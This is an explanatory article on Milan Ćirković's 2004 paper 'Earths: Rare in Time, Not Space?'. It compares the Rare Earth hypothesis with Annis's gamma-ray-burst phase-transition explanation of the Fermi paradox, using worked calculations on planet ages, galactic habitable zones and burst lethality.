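# Ćirković's "Earths: Rare in Time, Not Space?" and the Rare Earth hypothesis

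## The Fermi paradox, the Rare Earth hypothesis and Ćirković's paper

*Earths: Rare in Time, Not Space?* (2004) is a seven-page paper by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, on the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the great age and size of our Galaxy and the lack of any sign of other civilizations. Ćirković compared two explanations. The palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued that complex life (animals and similarly complex organisms, not microbes) needs a combination of conditions that very few planets meet. The astrophysicist James Annis argued that suitable planets may be plentiful, but that Galaxy-wide catastrophes held complex life back on all of them until recently. Ćirković found slight reasons to prefer Annis's explanation.

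### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. The question has force because settlers could cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, as Annis (1999) estimated in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and roughly 10 billion years (10 Gyr) old. If stars are about a light year apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, each hop takes ten years. Annis allowed 1,000 years per hop because settlers would not move on at once. The frontier then advances at a thousandth of the speed of light and crosses the Galaxy in 100 million years (100 Myr), or one per cent of the Galaxy's age.

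Other estimates differ, but not by enough to remove the problem. In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the proposed solutions, Ćirković (2009) gives a range of 1 to 100 Myr. The shortest times are for self-replicating probes, which would multiply exponentially by building copies of themselves from local materials at every star. William Newman and Carl Sagan modelled settlement as a slow diffusion and estimated about 1 Gyr.

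The age of the Galaxy overstates the time available for civilizations to arise, since the earliest stars had few of the heavy elements that make rocky planets. Ćirković therefore turned to the ages of the planets. Charles Lineweaver and colleagues had calculated that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 Gyr ago and that their median age is 6.4 ± 0.7 Gyr. Earth is about 4.5 Gyr old, so half of all such planets are at least about 1.9 Gyr older. That difference is nineteen times the longest crossing time in Ćirković's range and nearly twice Newman and Sagan's figure. Older planets imply older civilizations only if evolution elsewhere runs at roughly the same pace as on Earth, without long interruptions. Ward and Brownlee doubt that evolution gets as far as animals on most planets, and Annis doubts that it ran uninterrupted.

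Astronomers' observations count against these numbers. Annis pointed out that the nearest Sun-like stars show no artificial radio emission, that nobody has re-engineered Venus or Mars, and that the asteroids appear to follow the orbits in which they formed. The science-fiction writer and astronomer David Brin named this absence the Great Silence. The evidence that large engineering works are absent is good, but the evidence is weaker for small objects. Ćirković conceded that, given the volume of the Solar System, believing it contains no alien artefact remains "an act of faith".

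A single expanding civilization could fill the Galaxy, so an explanation of why we see no sign of others must apply to nearly every planet that could have produced one. Ćirković, following Brin, therefore gave little weight to the idea that civilizations destroy themselves in nuclear wars, because that would require the same accident to happen independently on every inhabited world.

### The Rare Earth hypothesis

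In *Rare Earth: Why Complex Life Is Uncommon in the Universe* (2000), Ward and Brownlee argued that microbial life is probably common but animal life is probably rare. Microbes appeared early in Earth's history, and some of their living relatives tolerate conditions that would kill any animal. Complex life appeared much later, after bacteria had been the only life on Earth for about four fifths of the history of life. Animals also depend on conditions that, in Ward and Brownlee's view, seldom occur together.

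The first condition is an orbit that keeps water liquid. Animals need a narrower range of distances from the star than microbes do, and Ward and Brownlee set its limits at mean surface temperatures of 0 and 50 °C. In *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'*, the planetary scientist Ramses Ramirez (2020) reviewed the book's conditions after two decades of planet discoveries and agreed that the range for complex life is only about half as wide as the ordinary habitable zone. Planets near the outer edge of the ordinary zone need so much carbon dioxide to keep warm that animals like Earth's could not breathe the air.

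A large moon steadies the tilt of a planet's axis. Earth's tilt varies between about 22 and 24.5 degrees. In early simulations of an Earth without the Moon, the tilt ranged from 0 to 85 degrees. In later ones it still swung by around 50 degrees, which Ramirez considered enough to make the climate lethal for complex life.

Ward and Brownlee also required a giant planet in a distant orbit, arguing that Jupiter's gravity diverts comets and asteroids that would otherwise hit Earth. Earlier work had estimated that this reduces impacts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The case for this condition has since weakened. Ćirković's 2009 review cited simulations by Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones in which giant planets often increased the number of impacts. If the finding held up, he thought it hard to imagine one more damaging to the hypothesis.

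Plate tectonics, the slow movement of the slabs that make up Earth's crust, builds continents and carries carbon into the interior, which volcanoes later release. Over long periods this cycle keeps the surface temperature within bounds. Plate tectonics needs internal heat from radioactive elements, and probably liquid water to lubricate the plates. Nobody knows how often it develops on other planets. Even for Earth, proposed dates for its start range from 4.2 to 0.85 Gyr ago, according to Ramirez.

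The planet's star must also lie in the galactic habitable zone, the part of the Galaxy where planets with complex life can exist. This zone excludes regions too far from the centre, where heavy elements are scarce, and regions too close to it, where stars explode frequently. Lineweaver and colleagues described the zone as a ring that contains at most a tenth of the Galaxy's stars. Finally, Ward and Brownlee thought that complex animals need a trigger. They stressed that rare upheavals, such as glaciations of the entire globe, may have contributed to the rise of complex life on Earth, where the main animal groups diversified quickly in the Cambrian explosion, a little over 500 Myr ago.

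One of the book's reasons for pessimism no longer holds. Ward and Brownlee wrote that only 5 to 6 per cent of stars had planets, but since the Kepler space telescope's survey, astronomers believe that nearly all stars do.

A short calculation shows how such a list produces rarity. Suppose that the Galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, a low estimate, and that each of the six conditions (orbit, moon, giant planet, plate tectonics, place in the Galaxy, trigger) holds in one case out of ten:

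(1/10)⁶ × 10¹¹ = 100,000 planets with complex life.

If each condition holds in one case out of fifty, the result is

(1/50)⁶ × 10¹¹ ≈ 6 planets.

These fractions are illustrative. Two have some support near the higher value: the tenth of stars in the galactic zone, and Ramirez's rough figure of 5 to 10 per cent for stars broadly similar to the Sun that have a rocky planet at a distance suited to complex life. For the rest, Earth is the only known example. Ward and Brownlee wrote a longer product of the same kind but did not calculate its value.

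The difference between 100,000 and six matters a good deal for the Fermi paradox. A hundred thousand complex biospheres among 10¹¹ stars would be "uncommon", the word in the book's subtitle, but the paradox would remain if even one of them produced a civilization that spread. To explain the silence, either the product must be about one, or intelligence must be very unlikely even where animals exist, which is a claim beyond the list of conditions.

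Multiplying the fractions in this way also assumes that the conditions are independent, so that a planet which meets one is no more likely than any other to meet the next. In general, the probability of having both A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*. Ward and Brownlee's own reasoning contradicts the assumption at least once. As Ramirez explains, they held plate tectonics to be rare because it would require the sort of collision that formed the Moon. If so, a planet with a large moon has already had the necessary collision, and a separate factor for plate tectonics counts it twice. If every such collision also started plate tectonics, the second calculation would give about 320 planets instead of six. Conversely, if meeting one condition makes another less likely, the product is too high.

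Ćirković raised a related objection. Earth formed in a system that contained Jupiter, so one cannot remove Jupiter, keep everything else the same and ask how Earth would have fared, because Earth might not have formed at all.

The calculation also ignores when things happen. Each fraction covers the whole history of the Galaxy, as do the fractions in the Drake equation, Frank Drake's 1961 formula for estimating the number of civilizations we might communicate with. In *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* (2003), Ćirković called this lack of temporal structure the equation's main shortcoming. Later work on galactic habitability has also considered timing. For example, *Habitability of galaxies and application of merger trees in astrobiology* (2019) replaces a fixed list of improbable requirements with "temporal windows" for particular evolutionary steps.

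### The 2004 paper

Ćirković published the comparison in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, volume 57, pages 53 to 59. Annis's proposal had appeared in the same journal five years earlier. The claims attributed here to the 2004 paper come from its abstract, which covers each in a sentence or so. The supporting detail comes from Ćirković's other papers of 2003 to 2009, chiefly *Cosmic Irony*, the paper on the Drake equation, the 2009 review and a numerical study with Branislav Vukotić. Where an argument appears only in those papers, its place in the 2004 paper is inferred.

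Ćirković begins the abstract by presenting the Rare Earth hypothesis alongside Annis's "phase-transition scenario", in which bursts of gamma rays from violent stellar events repeatedly wiped out land life across the Galaxy, until the bursts became infrequent enough for intelligence to evolve between them. The scenario is named after changes of state, such as water freezing, because in it the Galaxy goes from almost empty to full of intelligent life.

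He then states that the two explanations have important similarities in "self-selection of intelligent observers". Observers can exist only where and when conditions allow, so a proponent of either view can say that our presence on an unusual planet, or at an unusual date, should not surprise us. Our existence is compatible with both explanations, which makes them harder to tell apart than they look.

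To show the differences, Ćirković considers how long the Galaxy has been habitable and introduces a four-dimensional galactic habitable zone, which describes habitable regions by time as well as place. He adds that the "rarity" of complex biospheres can be made more precise in two ways. The abstract does not state them, but the title indicates that complex biospheres may be rare either because few planets ever have them or because many planets have them during only a small part of galactic history.

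Ćirković cautiously finds "slight reasons to prefer the phase-transition picture". He thinks it more important that one can discriminate between the hypotheses at all, which he takes as a sign of progress. He was less reserved in *Cosmic Irony* (2003), where he wrote that there were "more and more reasons to believe" Annis's model. In the 2009 review he argued that the Rare Earth hypothesis requires giving up the Copernican principle, the working assumption that our position is not special, whereas an explanation based on catastrophes requires giving up only gradualism, the assumption that change has always been slow and steady. Geologists had already largely abandoned gradualism, so he considered it by far the smaller loss. However, Annis's model also conflicts somewhat with the Copernican principle, because it places us in a special epoch. Ćirković acknowledged this in the paper on the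 Drake equation and promised to justify the assumption in "a subsequent study". He did not name that study, but the 2004 paper is a likely candidate because of its attention to observers and dates.

The question mark in the title suits the verdict. It appears in the paper's record in eNauka, Serbia's national research database, and in Ćirković's own citation of the paper in *Permanence*, an essay on another solution to the paradox. The publisher's online listing omits it and gives the title as an assertion, *Earths – Rare in Time, Not in Space*.

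The phrase comes from *Cosmic Irony*, where Ćirković argued that the time intelligence needs to evolve varies within the Galaxy with a planet's distance from the galactic centre, its local hazards and, above all, the epoch. Paraphrasing the title of Ward and Brownlee's book, he concluded that "Earths might be rare in time, not in space".

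## What it means for complex life to be rare in space or in time

The title of Ćirković's paper distinguishes rarity in space from rarity in time. The exact definitions and notation below are a reconstruction.

### The two definitions

Let f(t) be the fraction of otherwise habitable planets that have complex life at time t. Otherwise habitable planets are rocky planets with liquid water, where at least microbes could live.

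- Complex life is *rare in space* if f(t) is tiny at every date.
- Complex life is *rare in time* if f(t) was near zero for most of galactic history but can become large.

The result depends on which planets one counts. Among planets that meet all of Ward and Brownlee's conditions, f could be close to 1 even if their hypothesis is correct. Their claim concerns the much larger set of planets that have water but lack a large moon or plate tectonics, for example.

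Ćirković came close to this notation in his 2003 paper on the Drake equation. Its toy model includes a date, t_p, when lethal events became infrequent enough for complex life to emerge, which means that f is near zero before t_p and rises afterwards. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007), by Vukotić and Ćirković, describes the same idea through evolutionary clocks, which run at different rates on different planets and which galactic events occasionally reset. Life and intelligence may then exist in many places in the Galaxy.

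A worked example can start from the estimate by Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, that the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets, give or take a factor of ten. Their definition of "Earth-like" is broad enough to include Venus and Mars.

Suppose that f is 6 × 10⁻⁹ at every date. Six of the billion planets then have complex life at any time, as in the more pessimistic product of Ward and Brownlee's conditions. Now suppose instead that f was 6 × 10⁻⁹ until 600 Myr ago and has since risen to one in a thousand. A survey of the Galaxy 1 Gyr ago would have turned up six planets with complex life in either case. A survey today would turn up six in the first case and a million in the second. (Holding the total at a billion distorts the history only slightly, because about 80 per cent of the planets already existed when Earth formed.)

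The two cases also lead to different outcomes over the next 100 Myr. If complex life is rare in space, little changes unless humans, or the inhabitants of one of the other five planets, begin to settle the Galaxy. Suppose instead that it is rare in time, and that one in a thousand of the million biospheres produces a civilization that spreads between stars. If these thousand civilizations appear at an even rate over the next 1 Gyr, about a hundred would appear in the next 100 Myr, or one every million years. Since even slow settlers could cross the Galaxy in about 100 Myr, the silence would probably end within roughly that time.

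The same arithmetic limits how long ago civilizations can have begun to appear. If they had been appearing at this rate for 200 Myr, about a hundred would already have had at least 100 Myr to reach us. Rarity in time therefore explains the silence only if the first civilizations are appearing about now. Ćirković accepted this in *Cosmic Irony*, where he wrote that other planets have reached roughly Earth's level of complexity but their inhabitants have not had enough time to get here.

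### The ages of Earth-like planets

"Rare in time" means that complex life on Earth-like planets would be late, not that the planets formed recently. Most of these planets are probably older than Earth.

The main source for this is Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*. He started from the rate at which stars have formed over cosmic history and asked what fraction of new stars at each date could have had an Earth-like planet. That fraction depends on the star's content of elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals. With too few metals, there is not enough material for a rocky planet. With too many, giant planets tend to form and migrate inward, and Lineweaver assumed that they destroy any Earth-like planet on the way. He therefore wrote:

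P(having an Earth) = P(producing an Earth) × [1 − P(destroying it)].

For the first factor, he assumed that the probability is zero at a tenth of the Sun's metal content and rises in proportion to metal content above that level. For the second, he compared the metal content of 32 stars with close-in giant planets to that of nearby Sun-like stars. About 5 per cent of stars with the Sun's metal content have such a planet, compared with about 20 per cent of those with 1.6 times as much and more than 95 per cent of those with over 2.5 times as much.

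The early Universe had no metals. Stars made them, so Lineweaver added up past star formation to estimate the average metal content at each date, and allowed for a spread around the average. The rate at which Earth-like planets formed is then

planet formation rate(t) = A × star formation rate(t) × h(t),

where A is the share of star-forming material that goes into Sun-like stars, about 5 per cent, and h(t) is the fraction of stars forming at date t that can have an Earth. (Lineweaver's own symbol for this fraction is f, which here stands for something else.) The need for metals delayed the first Earths by about 1.5 Gyr after the first stars. Even so, their average age came out at 6.4 ± 0.9 Gyr, which is 1.8 Gyr more than Earth's, and 74 ± 9 per cent of them are older than Earth.

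The 2009 review and Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, both give 6.4 Gyr as the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way, whereas Lineweaver's paper gives it as the mean age of those orbiting Sun-like stars across the whole Universe. The mean and median are probably close, since 68 per cent of the planets are between 3.3 and 9.3 Gyr old, but that doesn't establish whether the figure holds for our own Galaxy.

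The result makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve because it rules out an easy answer, that nobody has arrived because suitable planets are new. Ćirković estimated in the 2009 review that, if evolution were steady, millions of planets in the Milky Way would have civilizations about a billion years old. Lineweaver was more careful about inferring life from planets. He wrote that treating his distribution as the ages of planets with life requires assuming that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts matter less than metals and that life, once it starts, lasts. Under Annis's hypothesis, neither assumption holds for complex life.

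Newer estimates have mostly supported Lineweaver. Behroozi and Peeples assumed that Earth-like planets form equally well at any metal content and still found that Earth formed after about 80 per cent of those that now exist, in both the Milky Way and the Universe. Earth is early if planets yet to form are counted, since it precedes about 61 per cent of all those that the Milky Way and the neighbouring Andromeda galaxy will ever have. In *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016), Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues estimated mean ages of 7 ± 1 Gyr for rocky planets of Sun-like stars and 8 ± 1 Gyr for those of red dwarfs, the small, long-lived stars that make up most of the total.

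Some recent figures look like exceptions because they count planets on our past light cone, that is, as we would see them now, and we see distant galaxies as they were when their planets were young. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, counted about 10¹⁸ habitable Earths this way, of which only a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours. Counted the same way, the planets in Zackrisson and colleagues' estimate have a mean age of only 1.7 Gyr. For settlers within our own Galaxy, the planets' present-day ages matter instead.

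Direct measurements are less decisive. *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025), a catalogue of rocky planets in the habitable zones of their stars, has age estimates for 46 of the host stars. Just under half of these (22) are nominally older than Earth, compared with the three quarters that Lineweaver calculated. However, the sample is small and favours cool stars, whose planets are easier to detect, and *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) warns that errors in stellar ages are often large. The same paper still considers some known rocky planets likely to be several billion years older than Earth, including those in a system about 11 Gyr old.

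### The galactic habitable zone

*The Galactic Habitable Zone I. Galactic Chemical Evolution* (Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward, 2001) introduced the galactic habitable zone by analogy with the habitable zone around a star. Brownlee and Ward also wrote *Rare Earth*, so the paper is good evidence of how much their view depended on dates.

The outer limit of the galactic habitable zone, where metals become too scarce, depended heavily on the assumptions used to calculate it. Gonzalez and colleagues assumed that a planet's mass is proportional to the 1.5th power of the metal content, so that half the Sun's metals give a planet about a third as massive as Earth, which was roughly the least they thought habitable. The metal content of the gas between the stars falls by about 15 per cent for every kiloparsec (3,260 light years) farther from the galactic centre and rises by about 8 per cent every billion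 years, so the outer limit moves outward by about half a kiloparsec every billion years.

Gonzalez and colleagues also limited the zone in time. The radioactive elements whose heat drives plate tectonics (potassium, thorium and uranium) are becoming scarcer relative to iron. If Earth is typical, a planet of the same mass that forms today will have only about 60 per cent of Earth's present radioactive heating when it reaches Earth's age. Habitable planets with long-lasting geological activity can therefore exist only during a "window of time", which they thought was slowly closing.

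Ward and Brownlee's view therefore concerned time as well as space. Unlike Annis's dates, theirs concern the periods in which suitable planets can form, which change gradually over billions of years. On their view, prospects for complex life worsen as this window closes, whereas Annis expected them to improve. The two views overlap on explosions. Gonzalez and colleagues named supernovae and gamma-ray bursts among the causes of the zone's inner limit, and noted that such events were more frequent in the early Universe. Ćirković remarked in 2003 that assuming a transition date was "entirely in accord with the tenets" of the Rare Earth hypothesis.

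Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004), in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, made the zone an explicit function of place and date. For each distance r from the galactic centre and each date t at which a star might form, they multiplied four terms:

P(r, t) = star formation rate × P(metals) × P(enough time) × P(surviving supernovae).

The second term comes from Lineweaver's earlier paper. The third is based on the assumption that complex life takes 4 ± 1 Gyr to evolve, as it did on Earth. The fourth compares the supernovae expected near the star in its first 4 Gyr with those near the Sun. The probability of survival is about 1 at half the Sun's exposure, 0.5 at twice the Sun's exposure, and 0 at four times. In the inner Galaxy the exposure was once twenty times the Sun's. The resulting zone is a ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the centre, which includes the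 Sun and consists of stars that formed between 8 and 4 Gyr ago. It widens with time but stays centred at about 8 kiloparsecs, instead of moving outward as Gonzalez and colleagues had proposed.

A map of places alone shows only whether a planet is in the zone. Adding dates lets one also ask when the planet's surroundings became safe and whether they stayed safe for long enough. A four-dimensional zone has three coordinates for place and one for date, although Lineweaver and colleagues needed only distance and date because they averaged over the rest of the disk.

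Their map shows the formation dates of the stars most likely to have complex life today, so it does not give f(t). It does allow a rough estimate. If the zone appeared about 8 Gyr ago and complex life takes about 4 Gyr to develop, the first complex life would have appeared about 4 Gyr ago. That is forty times as long as slow settlers need to cross the Galaxy. In Lineweaver and colleagues' model, metals and supernovae therefore delay complex life by much less than Annis's explanation requires.

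The age gap within our own Galaxy also depends on the model's assumptions. About 75 per cent of the stars in the zone are older than the Sun, but this share drops to about 30 per cent without the requirement of 4 Gyr for evolution. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) estimates that about 77 per cent of the stars that might have complex life are older than the Sun, and its zone appeared earlier and lies farther out.

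Other astronomers doubt that the zone excludes much. Prantzos, in *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* (2006), repeated the calculation of Lineweaver and colleagues with a weaker dependence on metals, because new simulations had produced plenty of Earth-sized planets around metal-poor stars. He concluded that the entire disk may now suit complex life. *A Model of Habitability Within the Milky Way Galaxy* (2011) reached the same conclusion about the present disk. *Habitability of galaxies and application of merger trees in astrobiology* goes further and describes it as practically certain that the original Rare Earth theorists put too much weight on metals. If so, a planet's position in the Galaxy does little to make complex life rare, and the Rare Earth hypothesis has to rely on conditions within planetary systems, such as moons and plate tectonics.

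### Hard cases

Suppose that each of the billion planets has animals, but only for 100 Myr, at a random point in a span of 10 Gyr. At any date, one planet in a hundred has them, or ten million in all. This is not rarity in time as defined above, because f is constant, even though animals occupy each planet for only a hundredth of its history. The number would fall to six only if animals died out after 60 years on each planet. Short habitable periods can therefore explain the silence only if few planets have them (rarity in space) or if they all begin late (rarity in time).

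If the zone is a ring two kiloparsecs wide that moves outward at half a kiloparsec per Gyr, it takes 4 Gyr to pass a given point. Planets there can have complex life only during that period, so complex life is rare in time locally. But if the ring always contains about the same number of suitable planets, f for the whole Galaxy hardly changes. Describing both facts requires a function of both place and time, f(r, t).

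The fraction f can also rise without catastrophes. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) adds time to equations like Ward and Brownlee's by treating evolution as a series of improbable steps. While few planets have completed all n steps, the fraction that have grows as the nth power of the time available. With four steps, one of the values used in the paper, doubling the time multiplies the fraction by sixteen. Complex life then becomes more common as the Galaxy ages, but older planets keep their 2 Gyr head start. Slow evolution is therefore not enough for Annis's explanation, which requires something to remove that head start.

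Finally, complex life may be held back in both ways at once. One can split the fraction into two factors,

f(t) = s × g(t),

where s is the fraction of habitable planets that meet the lasting conditions for complex life, and g(t) is the share of those planets that actually have it at date t. The Rare Earth hypothesis makes s tiny. Annis's hypothesis keeps g near zero until recently. Let s be one in a million, and let g rise from almost zero to one. A Galaxy with a billion habitable planets then goes from almost no complex biospheres to a thousand. Complex life is still rare in space, since f never exceeds one in a million, but the thousand biospheres all appeared late, as Annis proposed.

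The two hypotheses therefore conflict only if each is taken as a complete explanation of the silence. A survey showing that large moons are uncommon would lower the estimate of s without affecting that of g, while a better record of gamma-ray bursts would inform the estimate of g but not that of s. The two factors are not completely separate, because s itself changes over billions of years as metals build up.

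## How lethal events could have delayed complex life across the Galaxy

According to Annis, gamma-ray bursts removed the advantage older planets had from forming earlier. These bursts are brief, very energetic flashes from collapsing massive stars or merging neutron stars.

### Annis's model

The argument has four premises:

1. Every burst in the Galaxy destroys most land life on all its planets.
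2. Bursts become less frequent as the Galaxy ages.
3. Intelligence evolves on land and needs about 200 Myr there without interruption.
4. The average time between bursts has now risen to about 200 Myr.

If all four hold, intelligence could hardly have evolved earlier and should now be appearing on many planets at once.

Annis assumed the first premise. He noted that a burst could damage the ozone layer, and that losing half the ozone would multiply the most harmful ultraviolet light by fifty, but he did not show that this would happen across the Galaxy. For the second, he pointed out that neutron stars come from massive stars and that star formation peaked about 10 Gyr ago. He therefore let the burst rate fall exponentially,

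r(t) = r(0) exp(−t/τ),

and chose τ = 2.5 Gyr as a plausible value.

The present rate follows from the number of bursts that astronomers detect, about 300 a year. Annis divided these among the billion or so galaxies in the observable Universe, which gives each galaxy one burst every 3.3 Myr on average. If the bursts have been going on for a time A, their average rate is

r(0) × (τ/A) × [1 − exp(−A/τ)].

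Annis took the Universe's age, A, to be 15 Gyr. An average of one burst per 3.3 Myr then gives r(0) ≈ 1.8 per Myr. The rate today is 1.8 × exp(−6) ≈ 0.0045 per Myr, or one burst every 220 Myr. With the current estimate of 13.8 Gyr, the same steps give one every 150 Myr.

Annis based the 200 Myr for intelligence on the history of animals on Earth. Fish have had 500 Myr and dinosaurs had 200 Myr without developing language or mathematics, so he concluded that time alone is not enough and that animals must first become sufficiently complex. His evidence was brain size. Among vertebrates, brain mass rises roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass, but birds and mammals have brains about ten times heavier than those of fish and reptiles of the same size. He allowed about 100 Myr for such animals to evolve on land and another 100 Myr for one of them to become intelligent. Both figures are based on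 a single planet and are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Quiet intervals in the past

The fourth premise compares averages, but bursts happen at random, so some quiet intervals are much longer than average. One early interval of 200 Myr could have been enough for a civilization to arise and fill the Galaxy. Annis did not estimate how many such intervals there were. The calculation below is new and uses his figures.

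Every burst starts a quiet interval. During a short time ds at date s, the expected number of bursts is r(s) ds, and the probability that none follows within a time T is about exp(−T r(s)). The expected number of quiet intervals of at least T that began before date t is therefore

N(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) exp(−T r(s)) ds.

Since r falls exponentially, ds = −τ dr/r. The integral becomes

N(t) = (τ/T) [exp(−T r(t)) − exp(−T r(0))] ≈ (τ/T) exp(−T r(t)).

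The second term is negligible because the earliest bursts came about every half a million years.

This calculation covers intervals that began more than 2 Gyr ago, early enough to leave ample time for settlement. On Annis's figures, bursts occurred about every 100 Myr during that period. For T = 200 Myr, N is 12.5 × exp(−2), or about 1.7. The table gives N for other values of T and for the current estimate of the Universe's age.

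| Time that intelligence needs (T) | Intervals expected, age 15 Gyr | Intervals expected, age 13.8 Gyr |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Myr | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| 400 Myr | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 500 Myr | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The approximation treats the burst rate as constant within each interval. Allowing for the rate's decline raises the figures from 1.7 to 1.9 and from 0.03 to 0.06, which does not change the argument.

The chance of at least one such interval is about 80 per cent if the expected number is 1.7, and about even if it is 0.65. Nearly all of the 1.7 expected intervals began between 4 and 2 Gyr ago, when many older planets would already have had animals ready to move onto land, if evolution there ran at Earth's pace. The cut-off of 2 Gyr also favours Annis, because counting every interval that began at least 300 Myr ago, which allows 200 Myr for evolution and 100 Myr for settlement, raises the expected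 number to about 4.6. His own figures therefore make an early civilization likely, and his argument for a delay fails.

Annis's explanation holds if intelligence takes longer to evolve than he assumed. He considered 400 Myr, the time that life has been on land, and rejected it as an overestimate, but his explanation works much better with that figure than with his own. However, if intelligence needs 500 Myr, the expected number of long enough intervals between lethal events completed by today is also well below one, so humans would exist only because of an unusually long interval.

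### What a burst does to a planet

The atmosphere stops gamma rays, so most of the harm is indirect. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz, 2026) describes the sequence. The radiation splits nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the free nitrogen combines with oxygen to form nitric oxide. Nitric oxide destroys ozone as a catalyst (NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂), so a small amount removes a great deal. Winds spread these gases to the side of the planet that faced away from the burst. The ozone layer takes about a decade to recover, and in the meantime ultraviolet light from the planet's star reaches the surface.

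In 2003, Ćirković expected worse damage, writing that the ozone would be gone for thousands of years and that a later pulse of cosmic rays would penetrate even rock. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, considered cosmic rays less important because the Galaxy's magnetic field deflects most of those from more than about a kiloparsec away.

Piran and Jimenez took 100 kilojoules per square metre as the lethal dose, citing atmospheric simulations in which it removed 91 per cent of the ozone. Gowanlock (2016), in *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy*, reported that 91 per cent was the greatest local loss in those simulations, at an altitude of 32 kilometres, and that the global average was 36 per cent. Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, also give the loss as about a third,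 lasting several years, with 16 times the usual damage to DNA. That could cause a mass extinction, but most of the ozone would remain.

### Whether one burst can affect the whole Galaxy

Annis calculated that a burst at the galactic centre would shine on Earth with a tenth of the Sun's intensity for a few seconds. Over ten seconds, this delivers about 1.4 kilojoules per square metre, about a seventieth of the dose that Piran and Jimenez considered lethal. Since the dose falls with the square of the distance, a burst of this energy is lethal only within about one kiloparsec.

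Other estimates of the lethal distance vary widely. Ćirković relied on a calculation by John Scalo and Craig Wheeler that put it at 14 kiloparsecs, enough to cover most of the habitable zone. Gowanlock used 2 kiloparsecs and thought even this might overstate the danger. Piran and Jimenez found that the bursts that contribute most to the risk are lethal out to a few kiloparsecs. Stronger bursts could affect much of the Galaxy but are extremely rare.

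Bursts also send their energy in two narrow beams. In Gowanlock's model, the beams cover a fiftieth of the sky, so for every burst that astronomers see, about fifty point elsewhere. The average risk to a planet stays the same, because the larger number of bursts offsets the narrowness of the beams. But Annis's explanation depends on bursts affecting planets across the Galaxy at the same time, whereas beamed bursts hit different planets at different times and, by chance, miss some for long periods.

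Piran and Jimenez estimated a 50 per cent chance that a lethal gamma-ray burst hit Earth in the last 500 Myr, and *Can life survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the high-redshift universe?* (2015) gives a similar rate, 0.93 per 500 Myr. For a rough calculation, suppose the recent rate was one per 500 Myr and the rate has fallen as in Annis's model. Five billion years ago it was then one per 70 Myr. If bursts hit planets independently, about 5 per cent of planets would still have had 200 Myr without one, which is 50 million out of a billion. Nearer the centre, at the radius that encloses half the Galaxy's mass, lethal bursts are about three times as frequent, and about one planet in 5,000 would have had 200 Myr without one. For independent bursts to leave none of the billion planets with such a gap, each planet would have to be hit about every 10 Myr.

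*Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) considers a model in which the exceptionally bright burst of October 2022 was one of a population of bursts with very narrow jets. If the model is correct, such bursts cause a mass extinction about every 500 Myr on planets throughout the Galaxy, including in regions that earlier studies considered safe. However, this is again an average for each planet, and extinctions on different planets would not coincide.

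### Other mechanisms and the Belgrade simulations

Ćirković and Vukotić replied to doubts about the reach of bursts by making the hypothesis more general. In *Astrobiological Phase Transition* (2008), they conceded that the size of the lethal zone was controversial and treated bursts as placeholders for any global regulation mechanism, meaning a process that sets back biospheres across much of the Galaxy together. Such a mechanism must also weaken over time. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* lists several candidates besides bursts: comet showers set off by the Galaxy's tidal forces, neutrinos from collapsing stars, clumps of dark matter, and climate changes when planetary systems cross spiral arms. The risks add up, so no single mechanism has to account for the whole delay.

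Adding more risks does not make them strike the whole Galaxy at once. Planetary systems cross spiral arms at different times, for example, so these crossings have the same weakness as beamed bursts. An outburst from the galactic core would come closer to the simultaneous effect that Annis's argument requires. J. N. Clarke proposed this in 1981, but Ćirković noted that astronomers seemed to have abandoned the idea as they learned more about the centre of the Galaxy.

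In 2007, Vukotić and Ćirković simulated the effects of synchronized catastrophes. They gave planets the ages that Lineweaver had calculated and assigned each a random time of at least 100 Myr for intelligence to evolve. Catastrophes struck at random, at an exponentially falling rate, and each one reset evolution on any given planet with probability Q. The pair ran the model five times with Q = 0.5 and five times with Q = 0.99, counting the planets on which intelligence had evolved at least once. With Q = 0.99, the count stayed level for long periods and then jumped. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) found similar steps with a million planets of equal age, with plateaus of about 1 Gyr. They used the result against Brandon Carter's argument that intelligent life is rare, which assumes that evolution on different planets is independent.

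The larger 2008 model had a billion stars in a disk 10 Gyr old, evolution times between 100 Myr and 100 Gyr, and a catastrophe rate that fell with a timescale of τ = 5 Gyr. As Q increased, fewer of the planets with intelligent life were older than Earth, and almost none were much older. Earth's age was close to the most likely one, although Ćirković and Vukotić had not built this into the model. They considered this result an advantage over the Rare Earth hypothesis because it makes Earth a typical inhabited planet.

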